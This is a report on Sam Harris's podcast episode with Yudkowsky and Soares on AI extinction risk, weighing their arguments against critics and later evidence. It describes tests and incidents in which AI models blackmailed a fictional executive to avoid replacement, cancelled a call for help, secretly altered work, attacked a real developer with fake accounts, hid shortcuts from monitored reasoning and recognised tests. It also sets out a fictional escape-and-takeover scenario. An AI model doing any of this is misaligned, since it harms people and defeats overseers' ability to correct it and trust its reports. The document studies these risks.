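# Yudkowsky and Soares on Sam Harris's Making Sense: "Can We Survive AI?" (September 2025)

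## What is this episode, and how much of it is public?

*Can We Survive AI?* is episode 434 of Making Sense, the podcast of the American neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. Harris released it on 16 September 2025, the day his two guests, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They believe that if anyone uses present methods to build a machine much smarter than people, it will pursue strange goals of its own and kill everybody as a side effect. Harris said at the start that the book's title sums up its whole message.

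Making Sense offers the first 36 minutes and 26 seconds of the episode free and keeps the rest for paying subscribers. Near the end of the free part, Harris reads from an *Atlantic* article about simulated tests in which chatbots deceived and blackmailed people and, in one scenario, shut off the alarms in a room where an imaginary executive was running out of oxygen. He is saying that this was presumably a case where "we think the AI didn't know" when the recording cuts to a subscription notice. He most likely meant that the AI didn't know it was in a test.

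By then the three men had discussed what alignment means, what surprised the guests about ChatGPT and its successors, the Turing test, how developers train these systems, and why a machine might protect its own existence. The argument for extinction gets a few sentences. Scepticism in the tech industry gets a remark about salaries. Several topics from the show notes do not come up at all:

- hallucinations, the confident falsehoods that language models produce;
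- the timeline for superintelligence;
- "the imaginary line between the internet and reality";
- how humanity might avoid a catastrophe;
- the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in so large a universe.

The public recording doesn't include the discussion of these topics, and the show notes give only the headings. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, but that doesn't show what they told Harris or how he replied.

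Speech-recognition software produced the transcript of the public part. It has no speaker labels and gives Yudkowsky's first name as "LAAzer". The context often shows who is talking, because Harris addresses a guest by name or a guest recalls his own past. Where it doesn't, this report can only attribute remarks to "the guests".

### The guests and their institute

Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about smarter-than-human AI. On Making Sense he recalled growing up with science books and science fiction, and a "click" on reading the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that forecasting breaks down once people build something smarter than themselves. Humans had become a bit smarter, more powerful and nicer over history, and the young Yudkowsky thought these changes were firmly linked. His autobiographical essay *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) describes how he came across the idea of smarter-than-human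 machines in 1996 and decided at once to spend his life creating them. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial, because he had built his own code of ethics by thinking. In 2000 he founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible.

Yudkowsky dates his first faint worry to 2001. According to his *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he then treated safety as a precaution: if you don't know whether one design will be friendly, pick another that you do know about. A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his view. Its plot needed a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He already saw natural selection and human intelligence as two opposed things, and the invented effect gave him a third to compare with them. All three squeeze the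 future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he realized that a machine could do this for any region, good or worthless. Looking back at the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose, leaving behind computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) places this realisation in late 2002, and he told Harris that around 2003 he understood it was "a big deal". The dates come from his memory. He says in the essays that he is unsure of the order of events and that people who were there have corrected him once.

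Soares came to the subject through Yudkowsky. He told Harris that he was 13 in 2003 and read Yudkowsky's arguments ten years later. He gives a longer account in his essay *On saving the world*. He was a software engineer at Google who spent his free time planning how to redesign government. While researching a website meant to teach clear thinking, he kept coming across LessWrong, a site where Yudkowsky had published a long series of essays on reasoning. These essays convinced him that he had been working on the wrong problem. He knew that hearing the case first from Yudkowsky might bias him towards it, so he spent many months going over the question from scratch. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI. Even so, the two guests' judgements may not be fully independent, since Yudkowsky persuaded Soares.

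When Soares became MIRI's executive director in June 2015, he described its work in *I am Nate Soares, AMA* (2015) as studying technical problems in long-term AI safety. That is no longer its main work. On the podcast, he described MIRI's mission as making sure that the development of machine intelligence is beneficial, and said that the best way to do this had at first seemed to be to "run out there and solve alignment". He said MIRI then got a series of "bits of sad news" about how fast alignment work was going compared with AI, until it was clear that "these lines were not going to cross". Yudkowsky said more bluntly that AI is going too fast and alignment too slowly, and that all MIRI can do with what it has learned is warn the world.

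According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), MIRI turned to alignment around 2003, spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community around the subject, concentrated on theory from 2013 and moved to engineering-heavy research in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the engineering-heavy push had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

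The reason was partly despair about research and partly that the release of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public far more willing to listen than MIRI expected. One of the guests described a similar experience to Harris. He would go to meetings with policymakers prepared with enough rebuttals to fill a book, but when he gave the simple version of the argument first, they would reply, "oh, yeah, that makes sense".

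Lisa Thiergart, at MIRI, dissented in a note added to the update. She argued that research remained the institute's real advantage in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence presented to regulators and AI companies was scarcer than philosophical argument presented to the public. A reader who replied to the update argued that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure is weak evidence that the problem will stay unsolved. That is a fair objection to what Yudkowsky told Harris, because he gave the lack of progress, "neither by ourselves nor by others", as MIRI's reason for changing course. He did say that those who claim great progress are very mistaken, but in the public part he doesn't name them or explain where they go wrong.

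### Where Harris stood

Harris opened the conversation by crediting Yudkowsky as one of the first people to make him concerned about AI. They had met at a conference in Puerto Rico, the first AI safety gathering Harris knew of, and in February 2018 Yudkowsky was the guest on episode 116, *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (2018). MIRI published a full, speaker-labeled transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), which makes the 2018 conversation much easier to use than the 2025 one.

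It also shows MIRI at an earlier stage. Near the end, Yudkowsky said that, thanks to early cryptocurrency investors, the institute was short of engineers rather than money, and he invited brilliant computer scientists among the listeners to apply. He feared then that a sloppy machine might be ready two years before a safe one, not that alignment was impossible. In 2025 he is still concerned about time, but he no longer expects a safe machine to be ready soon enough.

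Harris already held most of this position in 2018. He called "human-level" AI a mirage, arguing that any general system would be better than people at arithmetic, and probably much else, from its first day. He thought an unsafe machine would be easier to build than a safe one. He also suspected that many sceptics secretly believe only a biological brain can be generally intelligent. Yudkowsky was reluctant to make that charge because many of those sceptics would call it a straw man. Harris was more hopeful than Yudkowsky on one point, since he thinks greater intelligence brings better values in some areas. But he granted that no law of nature stops a very capable system from being indifferent to human wellbeing.

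Harris was a sympathetic interviewer. He said in his introduction to the next episode, *The Last Invention* (2025), that he doesn't really represent both sides of the controversy because he is "so in touch with one side of it". In the public part of episode 434, he raises a standard objection, that machines have no evolved drive to survive, but he presents it as something other people believe and lets the guests answer.

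### What they mean by superintelligence and alignment

The guests use "superintelligence" for machines smarter than people, though nobody defines it in the public part of the episode. The sense that fits their argument is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. Yudkowsky described this more fully in 2018. He said chimpanzees may well be better than we are at drawing ants out of a nest with a stick, but little in the human economy depends on that skill. He could imagine an AI so far ahead that people would contribute about as much to its economy as chimpanzees do to ours.

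In that same conversation, intelligence was defined as the ability to meet goals flexibly in many environments. Yudkowsky refined this by imagining all possible futures ranked from least to most wanted. An intelligent system is one that pushes what actually happens up that ranking, whether or not the ranking is a good one.

In 2025, Yudkowsky described alignment as the problem of making a very powerful AI that steers the world where its builders wanted it to go. The programmers of a chess machine define which positions count as a win, and the machine steers the board into one of them. The hard case is doing the same with the world instead of a board. For today's chatbots, alignment has a narrower meaning, which is that the system says and does roughly what its programmers had in mind.

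In this usage, an aligned machine does what its makers want, which may not be good. A chatbot that talks people into suicide is an alignment failure if its makers didn't want that. If they did, Yudkowsky said, it may be a failure of niceness, "but it's a success of alignment". Even a complete solution to alignment would therefore not settle who gives the orders or what they ask for.

Harris offered a warmer summary. The dream, he said, is a superintelligence that is "always corrigible", that keeps trying to work out what will increase human flourishing, and that never forms interests incompatible with ours even as ours change. Corrigible is the field's word for an AI that accepts correction and shutdown by its operators. Harris had glossed it in 2018 as our being able to tell the machine, "Well, that's not what we meant, come back". Was this a fair summary? Yudkowsky answered that there are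 three different goals here:

- a superintelligence that does what its operators order, with the result they expected and no surprising side effects;
- a superintelligence that runs the whole galaxy on benevolent principles, so that everybody lives happily, without any particular humans in charge;
- a superintelligence that has fun, cares about others of its kind and leads a good life of its own as a citizen of the galaxy.

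He said that all of them are important, but that you don't necessarily want to pursue them at the same time, "especially not when you're just starting out".

The distinction matters because Harris's dream asks for both obedience and benevolence, which can conflict. A machine that always accepts correction will accept it from cruel or foolish operators, while one that always does what is best for people has a reason to resist any correction it judges harmful. Harris was not sure he would sign up for the superintelligence with a life of its own, depending on what superintelligent fun involved.

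One of the guests replied that he would love to have these problems. Choosing among the goals assumes somebody can aim a superintelligence at one of them, and the guests think nobody is close to being able to do that, even for plain obedience. In 2018, Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the deliberately modest task of putting two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular level. The task raises no deep moral question, though an AI would have to invent new biotechnology to do it. He thought that getting an AI to do it without destroying everything else was already 90 per cent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%". The guests told Harris that developers currently get a system that goes vaguely in the direction they aimed for during training and diverges afterwards.

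## Why do Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would kill everyone?

Harris asked his guests to say plainly what is wrong with building superhuman AI, and why it doesn't matter who builds it or with what intentions. The answer on Making Sense takes a couple of minutes and comes down to three steps:

1. Developers grow modern AI models instead of writing them, and don't understand what comes out.
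2. The models therefore end up with drives that nobody chose.
3. If developers keep making such models smarter, they will get a superintelligence that pursues its strange drives and kills people as a side effect.

In the public part of the episode, Yudkowsky and Soares say little about why AI would get so far ahead of people, how software could kill anyone, or why everyone, rather than only some people, would die. Fuller explanations are in the book, in Soares's Clearer Thinking interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), and in MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay that Rob Bensinger mostly wrote and both guests reviewed.

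Yudkowsky and Soares claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built with present methods. The show notes overstate this by saying they believe superintelligence "would necessarily end humanity". Soares told Clearer Thinking that nothing in principle stops people from making an AI that does good things.

Kraus (2025) thinks even the narrower claim is unproven. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, he says the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

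### 1. Developers grow models instead of writing them

A language model starts out as an enormous collection of random numbers called weights. It uses them to calculate a probability for every word that might come next in a text, and at first its predictions are gibberish. The guests gave the example of a text that begins "Once upon a time". Nothing in the untrained model favors the correct first word, "once", over "antidisestablishmentarianism".

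Gradient descent corrects this a little. It calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would make "once" more likely, then moves each weight in that direction, furthest where a small change helps most. It then does the same for "upon", and so on through most of the text that developers can collect. After perhaps a year in data centres that use as much electricity as a small city, the model can talk.

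The weights adjusted for "once" also help to predict legal contracts and football reports. The guests stressed that no human wrote a fairy-tale module for the procedure to strengthen. The model has hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody knows what any of them means. People understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but they can't learn from it what the numbers do together.

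Harris asked how a company corrects a model like Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, after it has praised Hitler. Developers can change the system prompt, which is more text that tells the model how to behave, or they can fine-tune the model. To fine-tune it, they write sample questions, such as whether the model would like to kill Jews, and gradient descent turns up the weights that contribute to "no" and turns down those that contribute to "yes". This is the same procedure as in the original training, applied to far fewer examples. It makes "Hitler" less likely to be the next word, but nobody has found and removed the cause of the problem.

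Kraus accepts this part of the argument, and little in it is disputable. But it shows only that developers can't check a model's motives by reading its weights. The book compares developers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Most children still don't grow up to murder anyone. But parents can count on their child being human, and the guests think AI developers have no comparable protection.

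### 2. Training produces drives that nobody chose

In this argument, an AI can have a "drive" without having feelings. The book says a chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and exploits mistakes. MIRI argues that long, difficult tasks require this kind of persistence, because they involve returning to the goal each time a plan goes wrong. Companies that want AI to finish such tasks will therefore train it to be persistent.

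As evidence that an AI would persist in the wrong things, the guests mostly pointed in the public part of the episode to chatbots that misbehave against their makers' wishes. Soares explained the cause more fully on Clearer Thinking. He said training has to get results while the model is still simple, so it first instils shallow habits that happen to score well. Later training builds on these habits and becomes intertwined with them. A habit that merely overlaps with what the developers wanted can score as well as the behaviour they wanted.

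Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but it didn't make them care about that above all else. It gave them, among other things, a taste for sugar and fat, which kept their ancestors fed. Once people had the technology, they invented Oreos and birth control. Somebody watching early humans could have believed that they cared about reproduction itself or about other things that led to it. Both theories fit the same behaviour while people had few options. Soares concludes that a chatbot's helpfulness today is no evidence either way. Some people have responded by asking what evidence he would accept.

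The comparison with evolution shows that a gap can open between training and motive, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how wide the gap will be. Kraus points out that no engineer watched over evolution, paused it to check on it, set clever tests or made changes. AI developers do all of this. Soares's best reply is that their corrections tend to replace one set of odd drives with another, as when Musk tried to make Grok less "woke" and it started calling itself MechaHitler.

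The book also compares alignment to space probes, whose faults often show up only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where a runaway reaction can outpace the operators, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for the one weak spot. Kraus replies that comparisons can support the other side too, since nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the predecessors of any superintelligence have so far mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

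His main reason for hope is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to find the solution on its own "would itself be too smart, too dangerous", and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is clever enough to be useful and well behaved enough not to kill anyone. The guests' confidence depends on AI not becoming useful for this work before it becomes dangerous, and they haven't shown that it won't.

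### 3. A superintelligence pursues those drives and people die

Yudkowsky and Soares said that a superintelligence would kill us because it was changing the world for its own ends, "not because the AI hates us." In the same way, people building a skyscraper kill ants without hating them.

Harris's main challenge was an objection from sceptics. He said many people who were never worried about alignment see no reason for a machine to form goals that nobody programmed into it. They ask why such machines would want to survive, since they aren't "murderous primates" and natural selection didn't produce them.

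One of the guests replied with the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road to fetch somebody a coffee. If the robot walks in front of a bus, the coffee never arrives, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Staying intact is therefore an instrumental goal, which the robot can pursue without a survival instinct.

This is a good answer to the question Harris asked. It shows that a machine with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid destruction, but not that this reason outweighs everything else. A robot that also cared about pedestrians might let the bus hit it rather than push one of them into the road. Once it has delivered the coffee, the errand gives it no reason to go on existing. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay that defends the guests' conclusion, acknowledges that many goals would have to lead to strategies that kill everyone,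 not just to the same instrumental goals.

MIRI tries to fill this gap by arguing that, whatever a system's goal is, the system is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal, and has more power and resources. Operators who might shut it down or retrain it are then obstacles "in the same way that a wall counts as an obstacle".

Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, asked why an AI wouldn't decide it had enough, as people often do. Soares gave three answers. He said that people who have had enough of their careers go and spend time with their families rather than do nothing. He also said that many people seem unambitious only because they can't reshape the world, and would have plenty of wishes if a genie turned up. Finally, he said that companies could build a lazy AI but wouldn't profit from it. The last answer is the strongest, but it shows only that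 companies will build AI that works hard. They could also profit from one that works hard at a limited job and then stops.

The idea that very different goals lead to the same instrumental goals is known as instrumental convergence, and not everyone thinks the argument should rely on it so heavily. Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the concept has always been defined too vaguely to yield real predictions, and that on the best reading it describes AI behaviour poorly. Arepo, who writes under that name and claims no expertise, wants a framework based more on observation.

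The psychologist Steven Pinker has long held the view that Harris was describing. He wrote in 2015 that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", in a passage that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has quoted. In another article, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he called it a fallacy to think that intelligence implies "a will to power", since the two merely happen to go together in our species. In late 2026, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, he stood by his claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". That November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) criticized a forecast in which AI exterminates humanity in 2030. Four days later he was the guest on Michael Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (2026), where the first question in the show notes is whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for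 power.

Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that intelligence doesn't by itself bring a desire to dominate. But if goals are separate from intelligence, a smarter machine won't automatically be kind either, as the young Yudkowsky mistakenly thought it would be. Their argument also doesn't depend on the machine enjoying power. A chess program takes its opponent's pieces because that helps it win, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to take resources because they would help it achieve its goals.

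Pinker also argues that a machine that turned people into paperclips because it was oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would build it and put it in charge. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a machine that understands what people want but isn't motivated by it, even though its makers never meant it to be that way. So the disagreement is again about whether training can instil the right goals. Pinker is right that intelligence alone won't make a machine seek power, because it also needs lasting goals that conflict with ours.

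### How could a machine get so far ahead, and how would it reach us?

MIRI gives several reasons to think AI won't stop at the level of the best humans. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to the best ones within a year, and the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days without seeing any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain, but a company can often just buy more chips. AI may also speed up AI research, though Soares told Clearer Thinking that his argument doesn't depend on this.

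Go is easier for AI to learn than science, because a program can play itself any number of times and the winner is always clear. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026) quotes Pinker making this objection. He says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the letter, answers that each generation of GPT has been smarter than the last. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument that it will do so just before AI reaches human level. That is a fair answer to the claim that there is a ceiling, but it leaves open how far above us AI will get, and how soon.

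The public part of the episode only partly explains how a superintelligence could act outside a computer. Yudkowsky recalled people telling him years ago that they would keep it in a fortress on the Moon and blow it up if anything went wrong. He would reply that it would still be talking to humans, and ask, "are the humans secure?" An AI that can reliably persuade people can get them to act for it. He added that companies actually train their models on computers connected to the internet, before anyone has tested whether the models are safe.

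The book tells a fuller story about an AI called Sable. Sable steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Later it improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that build copies of themselves.

Kraus answers that intelligence isn't the same as power, and that people could stop Sable at each obstacle in the story. They could guard the weights and laboratories better, and have cheap, fast language models read everything a stronger AI writes. Inventing self-copying factories might still take a long time, and there could be billions of other capable AI agents that would oppose Sable.

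On the last point, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those other agents on their side either, and that the agents might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. On the speed of invention, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people. It concedes that they wouldn't make two hundred years of scientific progress every week, because experiments take time. But it argues that they could plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who can't run many tests, and could work with microbes or tiny machines, which allow quick experiments.

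Soares says people couldn't stop a superintelligence by unplugging it, because it would hide any sign of a problem until it had copies elsewhere. All these replies are stronger the further ahead of people the AI is. An AI only somewhat smarter than people might well fail against the defences Kraus describes, and its failure would be a warning.

### Why extinction and not just harm?

MIRI describes three ways an indifferent superintelligence would kill everyone. It might use up the air, water, sunlight and food that people need. It might remove people as rivals, since humans could build a second superintelligence with different goals. Or it might ignore people and build so many factories so fast that waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

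Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligence would rather trade with us than kill us, because even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI answers that this fails when one side gains more by overpowering the other. After people invented the car, they turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them.

People did keep some horses, however, because they liked them. Soares told Clearer Thinking that we wouldn't be saved by a superintelligence liking us a little. People cared about wolves a little, but bred them into dogs because they cared more about something that wasn't quite a wolf. An AI with some slight interest in humans might likewise replace them with something it preferred. That would be horrible, but there are still wolves, so the example doesn't show that nobody would survive. The claim that an indifferent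 superintelligence would kill every last person is less secure than the claim that it would be terribly dangerous.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus calls such confidence premature, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, so doubting the argument doesn't make it safe to go ahead.

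### What would happen first?

The last of Kraus's three questions is about the years before superintelligence. When Sable finishes its training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Yet in the story its makers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this implausible because lost jobs, deepfake scams or a bioterrorist attack could alarm the public long before then and lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus says would take a book of its own to assess.

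He also thinks developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. But according to the supplement, developers can test only an AI too weak to kill them, and the first one strong enough is in a different situation. Trusting the old methods at that point would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus asks why the two situations should differ so sharply. If AI improves gradually, the last system people can safely test may be very similar to the first one they can't.

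Soares's best reply is to compare chimpanzees with humans. Their brains are very similar, yet only humans have walked on the Moon or written scientific papers. He told Clearer Thinking that nobody knows where such thresholds in ability lie, so nobody can be confident that AI is far from one. But that uncertainty also means nobody can be confident that a threshold lies between the last safe test and the first dangerous machine.

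## Have the examples and forecasts in the conversation held up?

Yudkowsky and Soares told Harris that developers keep getting behaviour nobody asked for. They cited Microsoft's chatbot Sydney and ChatGPT's flattery of people who were losing touch with reality. Harris added the simulation in which models shut off an executive's alarms. All three cases are real, but the speakers left out important details.

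### Sydney, ChatGPT and the executive

Sydney was the internal name of a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation in which Sydney told him it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The guests said on Making Sense that Sydney also "tried to engage in blackmail". It made blackmail threats to other users, but had no means of carrying them out. The guests' main point still holds, that nobody at Microsoft could find a line of code about blackmail and switch it off. The company's first remedy was to limit users to short conversations.

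The guests said that ChatGPT, deep in a long conversation, would tell a person showing signs of mania that their ideas were revolutionary and that they were the chosen one. OpenAI has confirmed much of the background. It admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that a model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT far too flattering. OpenAI had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other checks on flattery.

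That explanation complicates the guests' lesson that developers "don't get what they trained for". OpenAI rewarded answers that people liked, and it got a model that told people what they liked to hear. This wasn't what the company wanted, but it was close to what it had rewarded, and a developer can correct a badly chosen reward more easily than a drive that has nothing to do with the training.

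Harris's example comes from a study that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the best-known scenario, a model working for a fictional company learns from company emails that it will soon be replaced and that the man responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

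In the alarm scenario, an executive is stuck in a server room that is running out of oxygen, which triggers an automatic call for help. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in a commentary that the model's job was to screen such alerts and that it could cancel any it judged unimportant. The models hadn't trapped the executive, but most of them cancelled the call for help when they faced replacement and his plans also conflicted with their goal.

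Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived". Its researchers had deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and they noted that real work usually offers other options. The percentages therefore don't measure how often chatbots blackmail people in ordinary use, but they do show that safety training had not ruled it out. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that direct instructions such as "do not jeopardize human safety" made the misbehaviour rarer but did not end it.

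Lynch, Hughes and colleagues write in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. They looked for new failures and found some. In a simulated AI laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, and in 11 of 20 runs it secretly altered the work while presenting it as normal. Another model did something similar once, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had searched for failures and tuned the scenario to some of the models.

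### Did the models think it was real?

The free recording stops just as Harris reaches this question. Anthropic's 2025 study contains a partial answer. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was a test, it blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and only 6.5% of runs where it said it was a test. Although a model's stated beliefs may not be what drives its behavior, this pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if the model had only been playing along with a story.

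Better evidence came from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the developer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm.

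Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the run in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 added statements or hints that the developer was a real person with no part in the test.

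After about four additions, the model usually described an attack as harmful and outside the rules when asked separately. But it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning". The model gave more bad reasons than any other model for thinking that the developer was simulated, and every clearly bad reason they found supported carrying on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI assistants as a sign that the developer was an AI, though human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files.

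The replay can't settle what the models in Anthropic's 2025 study believed about the executive. It was itself a simulation, which a model might notice. The plain prohibition worked in 22 of 25 samples, so Mythos 5 doesn't seem to have been determined to attack somebody. The researchers think it was determined to finish its task, though they say this is hard to establish.

### Can good behaviour in a test be trusted?

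One of the guests predicted to Harris that in "six months or two years" people would be boasting that their language models do the right thing when observed and give the right answers on ethics tests. He compared this with imperial China, which promoted officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The exams picked out people who knew what the examiners wanted to hear, but who didn't necessarily live by those ethics.

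Google described something similar in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had taught the model not to mention some of its shortcuts, as the exam analogy would suggest. But Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning, so its engineers had noticed the problem and knew how to avoid it.

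Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Such a result is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier Mythos model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. It did so most in scenarios about topics such as resisting shutdown, where a reliable result would be most useful.

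AISI had the same difficulty when it tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so in 1% or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did. But these newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models had better values or were just better at recognizing tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

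So the forecast was good. Models do behave better in tests, and outsiders can't be sure why. But doing well in an exam isn't a sign of bad character, and some of the emperor's officials were presumably honest. It would help to know how models behave when they have no reason to suspect an alignment test. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, for cases of models getting into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists four incidents and says the search found nothing else as bad. That suggests such break-ins are rare, though a Claude model did part of the reading and may have missed some.

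### Mathematics and AI research

Yudkowsky told Harris that AI could chat and write the sort of poor essay that high school teachers demand, but was "not doing original brilliant math research". He and much of the field had expected mathematics to be easier for AI than conversation or essays. His description was reasonable in September 2025. Models had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they still failed a well-known riddle about a surgeon if someone changed the story so that the usual answer no longer fitted.

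The conversation's picture of AI's mathematical ability was out of date within about a year. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came out in November 2026. Sable, the AI in the guests' book, can solve that problem shortly before it escapes. The real proof came without a catastrophe, so this much skill at mathematics doesn't by itself cause one.

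One of the guests was also surprised that AI had spent so long able to talk and write some code but not do AI research. That stage now seems to be ending. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be, in working time for a skilled human, for a model to complete it half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that this length, measured largely on software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

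Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws a stronger conclusion from another METR report, on the automation of research inside Anthropic. He thinks superintelligence is probably less than two years away unless somebody slows development. He cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI is already speeding up research as much as the scenario *AI 2027* expected for March 2027. Many readers had thought that scenario too fast. Jurkovic is arguing for a pause, and the step from faster research to superintelligence is an extrapolation. Still, people who were reassured in 2025 by AI's inability to do research have much less reason to be reassured now.

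### The fortress on the Moon

Harris was surprised by how little the companies try to contain their models. Yudkowsky had spent years on thought experiments about a "genie in a box", in which a laboratory keeps its strongest AI off the internet and has to decide whether to let it out. Harris said that laboratories don't seem to stop and make that decision. In his account, millions of people are using a model as soon as it is plausibly useful, and people find out only afterwards that Grok, for example, is "a proud Nazi".

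Yudkowsky replied that people had promised him a fortress on the Moon, which he said was easy for them to promise because they wouldn't have to pay for it. He couldn't prove to them that future companies would be careless, so he had argued that even careful ones would fail. He told Harris that, in reality, the companies "are just careless."

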